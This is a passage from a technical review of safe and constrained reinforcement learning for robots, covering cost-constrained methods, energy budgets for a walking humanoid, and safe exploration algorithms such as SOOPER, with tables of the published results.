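- **Below $p$**, the update increases the chance of success and ignores cost.
- **At or above $p$**, it reduces cost and increases the chance of success together. If the two gradients conflict, RAPCPO removes from each the part that works against the other.

Ignoring cost in this way is the reverse of CPO's recovery step, which ignores reward. An idle agent has an estimated success probability of zero, so for any $p$ above zero its low cost doesn't count in its favour. The agent may still fail to find the target. Pan and colleagues prove convergence only to policies that are locally optimal for this approximate objective. An idle policy can be locally optimal if no small change to it leads to the target.

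### Limits on the worst runs and on every run

Two of the methods that Pan and colleagues compared with RAPCPO use stricter limits than an expectation constraint. One limits the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which for a cost $Z$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\nu \left(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\bigr]\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, CVaR is the average over the worst 10% of runs. The earlier robot that averages 10 newton-metres but uses 55 in one run out of ten has a CVaR of 55. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced the algorithm, CPPO, and used it to limit how bad the lowest returns could be. Pan and colleagues applied it to costs.

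The other method, *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), keeps every run within its budget. It adds the remaining budget to the state, as RC-PPO does, and imposes a large penalty at every step after the budget runs out. The designer chooses the starting budget, whereas RC-PPO searches for it. When Sootla and colleagues hid the remaining budget from an agent balancing a double pendulum, the agent left much of it unused and did worse at the task. They acknowledge that a limit on every run can be too restrictive for some applications.

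### Cost and success in four tasks

Pan and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 and gave the constrained methods a cost limit equal to RAPCPO's average cost. They also gave these methods extra reward for approaching the target. The navigation task PointGoal and the aircraft task FixedWing were deterministic, while Hopper and HalfCheetah had 10% random noise in their actions. The table gives the success rate, then the average cost per run. The success rates are calculated from the paper's average costs for successful runs, failed runs and all runs. For RAPCPO, they are within four percentage points of the rates the paper states.

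| Method | PointGoal | FixedWing | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPCPO | 79%, 62 | 89%, 37 | 91%, 43 | 78%, 43 |
| RC-PPO | 76%, 108 | 87%, 57 | 92%, 65 | 77%, 71 |
| RESPO | 80%, 133 | 92%, 78 | 95%, 73 | 84%, 82 |
| Fixed penalty | 72%, 236 | 82%, 203 | 85%, 107 | 75%, 122 |
| CVaR limit (CPPO) | 45%, 97 | 45%, 51 | 52%, 69 | 37%, 57 |
| Limit on every run (Sauté) | 39%, 74 | 36%, 44 | 43%, 57 | 35%, 51 |

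RAPCPO had the lowest cost in every task. RESPO, which here limited expected cost, succeeded slightly more often but had about twice the cost. The RC-PPO figures seem to come from a version with twice as much training, since with equal training it succeeded in only 62% of PointGoal runs.

The CVaR limit and Sauté were far more conservative than the expectation constraint. Pan and colleagues explain that such strict limits suit costs that arise only in a few unsafe states, because a careful agent can avoid those states altogether, but here every movement had a cost. The choice of limit also put Sauté at a disadvantage, because even a policy with RAPCPO's average cost would exceed that average in some runs, and Sauté penalises every such run. A looser limit might have produced more successes. RESPO's success may be partly due to weak enforcement, but the table doesn't show this directly, because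 it reports undiscounted totals and RESPO's limit applied to discounted cost.

According to Pan and colleagues, Sauté and CPPO often kept costs low by staying in safe regions where they made no progress. But these agents did move. In PointGoal, a parked robot would incur almost no cost, while Sauté's failed runs had an average cost of 82, compared with 61 for its successful runs. The failed runs lasted the whole episode, and the robot used its motors throughout.

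### Varying the required probability

The clearest evidence about inaction comes from the noisy Hopper task, in which Pan and colleagues trained policies with different values of $p$.

| Required probability $p$ | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | very low | minimal |
| 0.1 to 0.7 | high | moderate |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | only slightly higher | much higher |

At $p = 0$, the policies kept the agent nearly still. Doing nothing meets this requirement, so RAPCPO reduces cost from the start, and the signal about the target is too weak to offset this. A requirement of just 0.1 prevented the problem.

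The success rate did not follow $p$ closely. When $p$ was 0.1, the policies needed to succeed in only one run in ten, but they succeeded far more often. Pan and colleagues attribute such surpluses to the combined update, which keeps increasing the chance of success after the policy has met the requirement. The bound's strictness about accidents probably contributes too. In this task, $p$ therefore served more to prevent inaction than to set the success rate precisely.

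At required probabilities of 0.8 and above, the cost rose so sharply that the researchers plotted it on a logarithmic scale. The Hopper is never certain to succeed, because every action includes random noise. At $p = 1$, an accurate estimate of its probability of success would therefore be below 1 in almost every state, so the updates would almost never take cost into account.

### What a learned certificate does not guarantee

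The theorem behind the certificate applies to the exact solution of the equation for $V$ under a fixed policy. RAPCPO instead uses a neural network's approximation of $V$, divided by the output of another network. The approximation can be wrong, especially in states the agent rarely visits, so a trained policy has no guaranteed probability of success, and the designer has to measure its success rate in test runs. A low value doesn't prove that a state is hopeless either, because the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) addresses this second limitation for verification, but not the errors of a learned approximation.

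*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the success probability of a fixed policy without discounting, so it needs no correction. The method must assume that the system always ends up in either the target or an unsafe state. A robot that rests forever violates this assumption, and without discounting, any constant value would satisfy the equation for its resting state. In RAPCPO, discounting forces the value of permanent rest to zero.

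Fontanari and colleagues also tested a learned probability as a safeguard. A simulated Hopper ran with a fast policy and switched to a cautious one whenever its predicted chance of success fell below 99%. It succeeded in 97.2% of runs, compared with 90.8% for the fast policy alone. With stronger noise than in training, the rate dropped to 91.0%. They believe the shortfall arose because the fast policy led the robot into states unlike those in the training data.

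Other researchers train networks that do come with a guarantee. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the leading approach, which searches for counterexamples while constructing the certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains a controller and its certificate together to guarantee a chosen probability of success. Its certificate relies on the system's governing equations, whereas RAPCPO can learn from a simulator alone.

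## An energy budget for a walking humanoid

RAPCPO makes success the requirement and minimises cost. In February 2026, Weidong Huang, Jingwen Zhang and colleagues did the reverse in *ECO*. They gave a humanoid robot an energy budget and rewarded it for walking. The robot, BRUCE, is 70 cm tall and weighs 4.8 kg. It learned to walk within the budget, although standing still would also have satisfied it. The experiments suggest that falling over early is another trivial way to meet an energy budget.

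### What the budget counts

A motor's mechanical power is its torque times the speed of its joint. The cost adds up the absolute power at BRUCE's ten leg joints, and the budget limits the expected total over an episode:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{10} |\tau_{t,j}\,\dot q_{t,j}|\,\Delta t\right] \le 60 \text{ J},$$

where $\tau$ is torque, $\dot q$ is joint speed and $\Delta t$ is the hundredth of a second between decisions. An episode lasts up to 24 seconds, so the budget allows an average of 2.5 W. It applies to a target speed of 0.1 m/s. For 0.15 and 0.2 m/s, the budgets are 70 and 80 J.

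A joint holding its position has zero speed, so a motionless robot uses no energy by this measure, even though real motors draw current to hold a pose.

BRUCE's other constraint is symmetry. If the policy receives the mirror image of a situation, its action should also be mirrored, and the average squared deviation from this may not exceed 0.05. A robot that stands still in a symmetrical pose meets this limit too. Standing still therefore satisfies both constraints, and only the reward can make walking the better policy.

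At each step, the robot earns up to 1.2 for following the commanded speed:

$$1.2\,\exp\bigl(-10\,\|v - v^{\text{cmd}}\|^2\bigr).$$

At a command of 0.1 m/s, this term hardly discourages standing, because a motionless robot still receives $1.2\,e^{-0.1} = 1.09$. The gait terms discourage it more. They reward having the right feet on the ground at each moment of the stride, time in the air, and lifting the swinging foot about 3 cm. A standing robot gets part of the first reward and none of the other two. A robot that marched on the spot would receive nearly the full reward, so a designer has to check the speed separately. BRUCE averaged 0.103 m/s in the training simulator, so it was walking forward rather than marching on the spot.

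The training algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with an adaptive multiplier for each constraint. Both multipliers start at zero, and the energy multiplier rises while BRUCE exceeds its energy budget. The paper's update formula has the opposite sign, but this must be a misprint, since the paper's objective and description of training both imply that the multiplier rises.

### Fixed penalties, barriers and multipliers

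Huang and colleagues compared several ways of enforcing the 60 J budget, with ten random seeds for each. The simplest was ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty on energy, and they tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1.

*IPO* (2019) introduced interior-point policy optimisation, which adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective:

$$J_R(\pi) + \kappa \log\bigl(b - J_C(\pi)\bigr).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the energy use $J_C(\pi)$ approaches the limit $b$. Differentiating it gives a penalty of $\kappa/(b - J_C)$ per extra joule, which depends on the slack $b - J_C$. With 20 J of slack, the penalty per joule is 0.05 at $\kappa = 1$ and 0.5 at $\kappa = 10$. The penalty never reaches zero, so IPO favours lower energy use even when the robot is far below its budget.

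P3O applies a fixed penalty to every joule above the budget and none to those below it. CRPO has no penalties. When the policy exceeds any limit, CRPO stops optimizing reward and reduces one of the violations, chosen at random, much like CPO's recovery step.

| Method | Result with a 60 J budget |
|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, nine weights | light penalties saved little energy, heavy ones caused instability and frequent falls |
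| IPO, $\kappa = 1$ | exceeded the budget |
| IPO, $\kappa = 10$ | met the budget, but with shorter episodes |
| P3O | met both limits, but took longer than PPO-Lagrangian |
| CRPO | met both limits, but training was unstable |
| PPO-Lagrangian | settled at 60 J with nearly the longest episodes |

Minitaur stood still under a heavy penalty, but BRUCE fell. A robot on two small feet needs frequent corrections to stay upright, and the simulator also pushed BRUCE every few seconds. A penalty that discourages these corrections is likely to make the robot lose its balance.

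The comparison puts fixed penalties at some disadvantage. All nine agents used a weight of 0.1 for symmetry, so the researchers searched only one of the two weights. They also did not try raising the penalty gradually during training, which had worked for ANYmal and the Go2. Still, the results show that a designer could try nine plausible weights without finding a good one.

### Falling early to save energy

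A robot can meet an energy budget for a whole episode by ending the episode early, because the total then stops growing. Huang and colleagues use episode length as a measure of stability, so a fall presumably ends the episode. Their unconstrained robot used about 100 J in an episode, an average of roughly 4.2 W. With the same gait, it could meet the 60 J budget by falling after 14.4 seconds, even though it would be using two thirds more power than the intended 2.5 W.

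A penalty on every step can encourage an agent to end its episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found this effect in a task where a pendulum had to stay upright and the episode ended if it leaned too far. When the objective was to minimise costs, this termination rule created a false optimum in which the pendulum tipped over quickly to avoid further costs. Adding a bonus for every step before termination removed the false optimum, as did replacing the costs with non-negative rewards.

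BRUCE receives both rewards and an energy penalty, so falling is better than staying up only if the penalty for staying up exceeds the reward. A motionless robot incurs no energy penalty and still receives reward for its posture and speed, so standing is better than falling at any multiplier. An early fall therefore can't be the best policy for a robot that is able to stand. It is a failure of learning, though it can look like success on a graph of energy per episode.

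The discount factors also make falling less attractive. In the training settings, they are 0.994 for reward and 0.90 for energy. At 100 decisions per second, these give effective horizons of about 1.7 seconds for reward and 0.1 seconds for energy. A policy update therefore reflects much more of the reward lost in a fall than of the energy saved.

The multiplier apparently responds to the undiscounted total, since that total settled at 60 J. This may explain why PPO-Lagrangian avoided falls better than heavy fixed penalties did. If BRUCE falls early, its total drops below the budget, the multiplier decreases, and the robot can relearn to stay upright. A fixed penalty stays the same, while IPO's penalty per joule shrinks but never reaches zero. The same mechanism probably helps at the start of training. An untrained humanoid soon falls and uses little energy, so the multiplier stays at zero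 until the robot has learned to stay upright for longer.

PPO-Lagrangian's long episodes show that it did not meet the budget by falling. IPO with $\kappa = 10$ may have met it partly by falling. The paper calls IPO's behaviour at this setting overly conservative but doesn't separate the energy saved by gentler walking from the energy saved by shorter episodes.

Other experiments have the same loophole. According to *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), episodes in the standard speed-limit tasks end when a robot falls, except for HalfCheetah and Swimmer, which have no failure condition. A Hopper can therefore reduce its total cost by falling. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, likewise define a run's cost as the total accumulated up to termination. They judge it together with the return from the same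 runs, because a policy can cut its cost by abandoning the task.

A limit on average power would stop BRUCE from meeting its energy budget by falling early. The robot that used 4.2 W would exceed a 2.5 W limit no matter how soon it fell. Letting episodes continue after a fall would not be enough, since a robot that lies still uses hardly any energy.

### How the researchers found 60 joules

Data sheets list torque limits but not how much energy a good walking policy needs. Huang and colleagues first trained the robot without constraints. It reached a normalised episode length of 0.9 within 1,500 training iterations, where 1 is the longest average length they observed. They then trained policies with budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J, and looked for the smallest budget that gave a similar episode length in the same number of iterations.

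An energy budget of 60 J worked. With 20 or 40 J, training did not produce comparably stable robots within the training time. A finer search in steps of 10 J found that 50 J could also work, so 60 J is workable but not the minimum energy for walking. The lowest workable budget may also depend on the training time and method. The humanoid in *Learning to Get Up* managed with tight torque limits only when training lowered them gradually. Huang and colleagues did not report trying this with the energy budget.

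Episode length alone can't show whether a robot is walking, because one that stood still for 24 seconds would pass with any budget, however small. The search therefore needs a speed check too, particularly because the speed reward is so weak at 0.1 m/s. The shorter episodes with small budgets suggest that those robots fell instead of standing still.

The designer still has to search, but over energy budgets instead of penalty weights. Trying all five budgets took about four hours, partly because the training runs could proceed in parallel. Budgets are easier to search because they are in joules and each result shows which value to try next. If 60 J works and 40 J doesn't, the designer knows to try 50 J. With penalty weights, one value may save no energy and the next may cause falls, and the designer can't tell from either weight how many joules the robot will use.

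The other settings mattered less than the choice of budget. The researchers varied the multiplier's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, and energy use settled near 60 J each time. At the lowest rate, the robot exceeded its budget by more at first because the multiplier took longer to rise.

### Energy use on the real robot

The researchers compared three controllers on the physical BRUCE: their own, PPO with an energy penalty, and model predictive control (MPC), which plans movements using a model of the robot. The table gives averages over ten runs of ten seconds each.

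| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W |
| PPO | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W |
| ECO | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W |

The paper states that MPC used about 6 times as much energy as ECO, and PPO 2.3 times as much. Those figures come from a graph of single runs. The averages in the table give ratios of 5.2 and 2.2. All three robots walked faster than the 0.1 m/s target, and the researchers selected runs with similar speeds to make the comparison fair.

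The saving applies to mechanical power at the leg motors. It does not include heat in the motors or the power the computer uses, so the battery would not last five times as long.

The differences were smaller in simulation. The researchers tested all three controllers in Gazebo, a simulator they had not used for training. There, ECO used between a quarter and a third of MPC's power and about 30% less than PPO. At the two higher speeds, ECO slightly exceeded its budget, using 3.51 W at 0.2 m/s when the limit was 3.33 W. A policy that meets a budget in one simulator may therefore exceed it in another.

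When the researchers pushed the simulated robot from eight directions, its energy-saving gait withstood stronger pushes than MPC and did about as well as PPO. On hardware, the robot walked with straighter knees, applied less torque at the knee and bounced less, though the researchers had not designed any of these features. They had expected that saving energy might also produce a heel-to-toe step, as in humans, but it did not, perhaps because that step would require BRUCE to lift its feet higher.

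### Why more constraints made training harder

Huang and colleagues also tried limiting self-collisions, foot speed during ground contact and foot clearance. With all five constraints, episodes became much shorter, and no algorithm met the limit on self-collisions. Removing that limit helped a little, and removing the one on foot speed helped more, but the robot did best with only the energy and symmetry constraints. With only the energy constraint, it walked unnaturally.

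Walking was still possible under the additional limits, because the researchers had set them to the values that the policy with two constraints had already reached. That policy came close to satisfying all five limits, but training failed to find it again. The limits left so little slack that even a slightly worse policy would violate them.

The paper offers several explanations. The costs differ greatly in size, so a critic that predicts them together may fit the small ones poorly. Self-collisions are hard to predict from joint angles because the network has to compute where each part of the body is. A humanoid also stands on a much smaller area than a four-legged robot, so it has fewer safe movements.

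The number of constraints cannot be the whole explanation. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained seven simulated robots with 11 constraints each. Six had four legs, and the seventh, the humanoid Atlas, met all 11 limits. Some constraints limited how often something could happen. For example, joints could be outside their permitted range at most 2.5% of the time. Others limited an average, such as how fast the feet slid during ground contact.

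They used a modified version of IPO. The original needs a policy that already meets every limit, since the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Kim and colleagues start from a looser limit and tighten it as the policy improves:

$$d_k^{\,i} = \max\bigl(d_k,\; J_{C_k}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, d_k\bigr),$$

where $d_k$ is the final limit and $\pi_i$ the current policy. Suppose the feet may slide at 0.2 m/s on average and currently slide at 1 m/s. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the working limit is 1.004 m/s. The policy is just inside it, where the barrier is steep, so the next update reduces sliding and the working limit follows. This may be why IPO did better than P3O in their tests, while Huang and colleagues found IPO harder to use. The strength of the barrier still mattered. When Kim and colleagues made it ten times stronger, the robot stayed far inside its limits and followed speed commands less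 well. When they made it ten times weaker, the robot violated some limits.

The robots could not satisfy the constraints by standing still. One constraint required each foot to be in the air for half of every stride and allowed it to deviate from this pattern at most 25% of the time. A robot with all its feet on the ground would deviate 50% of the time. Another constraint required the robot to lift its feet to a minimum height. Marching on the spot could still satisfy all 11 limits, so training still needed a reward for following speed commands.

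One constraint concerned the motors' torque limits, but none limited overall torque use. Torque use remained a fixed penalty in the reward, and the penalty's weight was the only reward setting the researchers had to adjust for each robot. An energy budget replaces this weight, although BRUCE's budget also had to change with its speed.

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *LOCU*, tested energy together with five other constraints on a simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot. At the start, its tilt and height exceeded their limits by a factor of about 30, while the updates for energy and obstacle contact were very weak. Such differences in scale make a standard method unreliable because it calculates one joint update from all the constraints. The standard method gave large weights to constraints it could barely improve and almost none to those that most needed correction. LOCU first drops constraints that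 cannot affect the next update, then converts the remaining directions into perpendicular ones of equal length. These steps avoided the problem, which supports the view that part of BRUCE's difficulty lay in the training method.

### Ending episodes as a punishment

For BRUCE, ending an episode early reduces the energy total. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) instead uses early endings to punish constraint violations. It trains Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, so that a violation can take away all its future reward. This works as a punishment only if future rewards are not negative.

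The idea built on *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), which trains an agent on a version of the task that ends when the agent violates a constraint. That rule was too strict for the Solo-12 robot, which had more than 60 constraints and probably violated at least one all the time at the start of training, so it earned no reward to learn from.

Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore made termination a matter of probability:

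$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max}\,\min\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

Here $c_i^+$ is the size of the current violation, $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations, and $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest probability for that constraint. Suppose the robot exceeds its torque limit by 1 newton-metre, the recent maximum is 2 and $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25. The probability is then 0.125, so the robot loses an eighth of its expected future reward. The simulation continues, so the robot can learn to recover. For most constraints, $p_i^{\max}$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. For knee and body collisions and hard foot impacts, it was 1 throughout.

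| Method on flat ground | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| End at any violation | 0 | not applicable |
| Probability up to 1 for every constraint | 0 | not applicable |
| P3O | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Inaction returned on an obstacle course, where the real robot often would not climb stairs sideways and succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts. On flat ground, constraints on foot contacts and time in the air discouraged the robot from standing still when it had a command to move. The researchers had switched these constraints off on rough ground to give the robot more freedom. A robot that stood still at the stairs would therefore lose some reward for speed but violate no gait constraint.

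Another version made following the speed command a constraint, so standing still could also end the robot's future reward. Success on the sideways stairs rose to 85%, but the share of time above the torque limit there rose from 0.3% to 1.8%. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the speed constraint made the robot more willing to try unsafe movements.

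## Inaction as a safe starting point for exploration

A simulated robot can fall thousands of times while it learns, but on real hardware a designer may want every policy the robot tries, including the first, to stay within the limits. Training must then start from a policy that the designer knows is safe before there are any training data, and doing nothing is often the only candidate. An immobile policy therefore allows training to begin here, although training in the Arena got stuck at one.

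Lagrangian methods don't protect a robot in this way, because the robot learns to respect its limit by breaking it.

### Learning from a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* that an agent with a known safe policy can learn without exceeding a limit $\tau$ on expected cost. The agent has $K$ episodes of $H$ steps in a problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions. It doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, but it knows a policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below $\tau$, as Slater's condition requires. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy in every episode must have an expected cost of at most $\tau$, though the cost of a single run may still exceed $\tau$.

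The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. After $N$ tries, its uncertainty is $\beta = \sqrt{Z/N}$, where $Z$ grows slowly with $K$ and $1/\delta$. It then adds a margin to its average measured reward $\hat r$ and cost $\hat c$:

$$r^+ = \hat r + \alpha_r\,\beta, \qquad c^+ = \hat c + (1+HS)\,\beta.$$

Both estimates are deliberately high, which is optimistic for reward and cautious for cost. Optimism encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions, but *DOPE* (2021) points out that optimism alone can select unsafe policies. In each episode, Liu and colleagues' algorithm therefore proceeds as follows:

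1. It computes the cautious cost of $\pi^0$. If this is at least halfway from $c^0$ to $\tau$, the agent runs $\pi^0$.
2. Otherwise, the agent may use any policy whose cautious cost is at most $\tau$. A linear programme finds the one with the highest optimistic reward.
3. The agent runs the chosen policy and updates its estimates.

The three-action robot shows how the set of permitted policies widens. In this example, each step is an episode, the torque limit is 0.4, and resting is the safe policy. For 100,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, $Z$ is about 18. The cautious cost of resting is $2\sqrt{18/N}$, which falls below the halfway mark of 0.2 only after 1,800 episodes of rest. By then, the robot has earned 2,700 fewer units of reward than it would have under the best policy.

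The robot still has no data on running. The formula's cautious estimate of the torque for running is about 8.5, although the true torque cannot exceed 1. Even so, the robot can now run in 2.4% of episodes and rest in the others. After 100 runs with an average measured torque of 0.8, the cautious estimate has dropped to 1.65, and the robot can run in at least 14% of episodes. With more data, this share approaches one half, which is the best share under this limit.

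### How slack affects regret

*Regret* is the total reward an agent loses during learning compared with the best feasible policy. Let $\Delta = \tau - c^0$ be the slack of the safe policy. Liu and colleagues prove that when $\Delta$ is at most 1, the regret is no more than the following, up to constants and logarithms:

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{S^3 A K}}{\Delta} \;+\; \frac{H^5 S^3 A}{\Delta^2}.$$

The regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as training continues, but both terms grow as the slack shrinks.

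The second term includes the opening phase, in which the agent only runs $\pi^0$. With little slack, the agent must measure the cost of $\pi^0$ very precisely before it can show that the constraint leaves room for other policies. The bound on the length of this phase is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$.

The first term comes from the later phase. The best policy may still be off limits because its cautious cost is too high, but the agent can mix it with $\pi^0$. The less slack $\pi^0$ has, the less of the best policy fits into the mixture. The reward bonus has to make up for this, so its weight is

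$$\alpha_r = (1+HS)\left(1+\frac{4H}{\Delta}\right).$$

A larger bonus makes the agent spend more time on actions that are merely unfamiliar.

The drone from the worked example has to hover at 0.3 of its maximum power, so its safe policy has much less slack than the resting robot's:

| | Resting robot | Hovering drone |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the safe policy | 0 | 0.3 |
| Slack under a limit of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
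| Opening episodes with the safe policy only | 1,800 | 28,800 |
| Weight $\alpha_r$ of the reward bonus | 22 | 82 |

Liu and colleagues also consider an agent that knows a safe policy with cost $c^0$ exists but doesn't know the policy itself. Their second algorithm, for this case, uses a Lagrange multiplier and a limit slightly stricter than the real one, by a margin that shrinks over time. Early episodes may break the real limit, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. In this total, cautious episodes can offset harmful ones. The agent needs to know the safe policy itself to avoid violations altogether.

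### Finding a safer policy first

Later algorithms lose less reward. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) makes the regret bound depend less on episode length, but the bound's main term is still inversely proportional to the slack. Its experiment took 200,000 episodes on a problem with three states, which is much smaller than a robot control problem.

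Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, distinguish the slack $d$ of the known policy from the largest slack $\rho$ that any policy has. Their algorithm first searches for a policy with slack of at least $\rho/2$, staying within the limits during the search, and then explores from that policy. Over $T$ episodes its regret is of order

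$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho}.$$

With $d = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.1$ and a million episodes, this comes to 11,000, ignoring constants. A bound of $\sqrt{T}/d$ would be 100,000.

Some of the delay caused by starting with little slack is unavoidable. Suppose two unfamiliar actions look alike, but one is safe and the other would break the limit. Until the agent can tell them apart, it can give them a combined probability of only about $d/\rho$. Each trial provides information of order $\rho^2$, so the agent needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to distinguish them. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that stays within the limits can do better, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

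The search for more slack doesn't help when the safe policy is resting, because no policy can use less torque than zero. But the three-action robot would benefit from how Zuo and Stradi's algorithm uses a known bound on the safe policy's cost. In the first episode, the algorithm assumes that an untested policy uses the highest possible torque, 1, and mixes it with resting. The robot can therefore try the untested policy with 40% probability straight away, instead of resting for 1,800 episodes. The hovering drone could do so with only 14% probability.

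### SOOPER: exploring until the prior has to take over

These algorithms keep a table of every state and action, which is impossible for most robots. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas with neural networks. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a *prior*, a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The prior usually does more than stay at rest, but it performs the task poorly.

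SOOPER learns a model of the robot's dynamics from its experience. The model is an ensemble of networks, and their disagreement $\sigma$ measures uncertainty. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far and $d$ is now the cost budget. $Q_c$ is a cautious estimate of the cost of taking action $a_t$ and following the prior from then on. It includes an extra charge for uncertainty, $\lambda_{\text{pessimism}}\|\sigma\|$, at every step. If the check fails, the prior chooses the action instead.

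Suppose the budget is 25 and a car has incurred a cost of 18, ignoring discounting. If the estimated cost for the proposed action is 5, the total is 23 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 9, the total is 27 and the prior takes over. The learned policy keeps control only while enough budget remains to hand over safely. If the prior could stay still at no cost, the learned policy could keep control until the budget was almost gone.

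The learned policy trains on simulated runs in the model. A run ends where the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. This gives the agent an incentive to avoid the handover if it can find a safe route that earns more. If the prior parks the car and the task rewards progress, the estimate would be close to zero, so the incentive would be strong.

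SOOPER also adds a reward for visiting uncertain states:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + (\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\lambda_{\text{expand}})\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\bigr)\right],$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the final payment included. The bonus leads the agent to try promising behaviour, and the resulting data reduce the charge for uncertainty. Policies that had seemed too risky then pass the check. Without the bonus, the agent might never collect the data that would show the best policy to be safe.

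### What SOOPER guarantees

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also show that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so average performance approaches the optimum.

The proofs assume smooth dynamics, an accurate measure of uncertainty and a prior that is safe from the start. They also assume that, from any state, the prior's cost is no higher than the best policy's. Resting meets the last condition under a torque limit. If the prior's cost is higher, SOOPER converges only to the best policy it can safely reach with that prior as its fallback.

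The regret bound also depends on slack, which here means the smallest amount of budget that would remain if the agent followed the best policy up to some moment and the prior policy afterwards. The bound grows with the inverse square of this slack.

### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The researchers compared SOOPER with other algorithms on five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, two walking tasks, navigation with the Point robot, and driving a race car. They trained each prior under altered dynamics, then continued training under the true dynamics, with five random seeds. In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit.

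The prior's quality had little effect on the final result. In the level-2 Goal task, SOOPER started from three priors that differed in conservatism and initial reward, and it reached near-optimal reward from each without breaking the limit. However, none of the three was a policy of doing nothing.

On the cart-pole task, raising $\lambda_{\text{pessimism}}$ made SOOPER meet the limit more reliably but reduced its reward somewhat. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best, because one that was too small left the set of permitted policies too narrow and one that was too large wasted episodes on exploration.

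SOOPER used the prior less and less when simulated runs ended at the handover. Without this rule, costs remained high in the cart-pole and race-car tasks because the agent got no signal that its choices were triggering the prior.

In a hardware test of SOOPER, a remote-controlled car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. A parked car would have incurred no cost, because only collisions and leaving the arena counted. Starting from a prior policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and met the cost limit throughout training, on average over five seeds. In a second experiment, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit.

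### How little an inactive agent learns

An agent that rests learns mostly about the effects of resting. The three-action robot learned nothing about walking or running from its 1,800 idle episodes. It could explore only because the algorithm then let it mix in untested actions.

In one experiment, Wendl and colleagues tested a fallback close to inaction. They halved the radius of the target in Point's level-1 Goal task, which made the target harder to find, and allowed 200 episodes of training. The fallback was either a policy trained on the larger target or a hand-written rule that braked the robot, used with an earlier algorithm called SAILR.

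| Learned policy starts from | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| policy for the larger target | the same policy (SOOPER) | learned fastest |
| policy for the larger target | braking (SAILR) | met the limit, but learned more slowly |
| scratch | policy for the larger target | did not converge |
| scratch | braking | did not converge |

Braking was safe enough but didn't help the robot find the target. SAILR also has a different rule for handing over control, so braking may not explain the whole difference between the first two rows. The third row shows that a competent fallback wasn't enough either. To learn in 200 episodes, the robot had to start with a policy that already contained some knowledge of the task.

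The theory has a similar limitation, because SOOPER's regret bound requires a prior with enough randomness in its actions that it occasionally does what the best policy would do. The bound contains the factor $\exp(D^2/2\sigma_a^2)$, where $D$ is the width of the action range and $\sigma_a$ is the spread of the prior's actions. For a motor command between −1 and 1, reducing the spread from 0.5 to 0.2 raises this factor from about 3,000 to about $5\times10^{21}$. Real learning times need not grow this much, but the bound gives no guarantee for a prior that never moves.

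### Systems that must act to stay safe

A walking robot that switches off its motors mid-stride falls over. In *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a separate fallback controller therefore takes over whenever a simulated robot leaves a region around its normal standing posture, and steers it back upright. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 for HalfCheetah, 43 for Ant and 21 for the four-legged Unitree Go1, and the final reward was at least as high.

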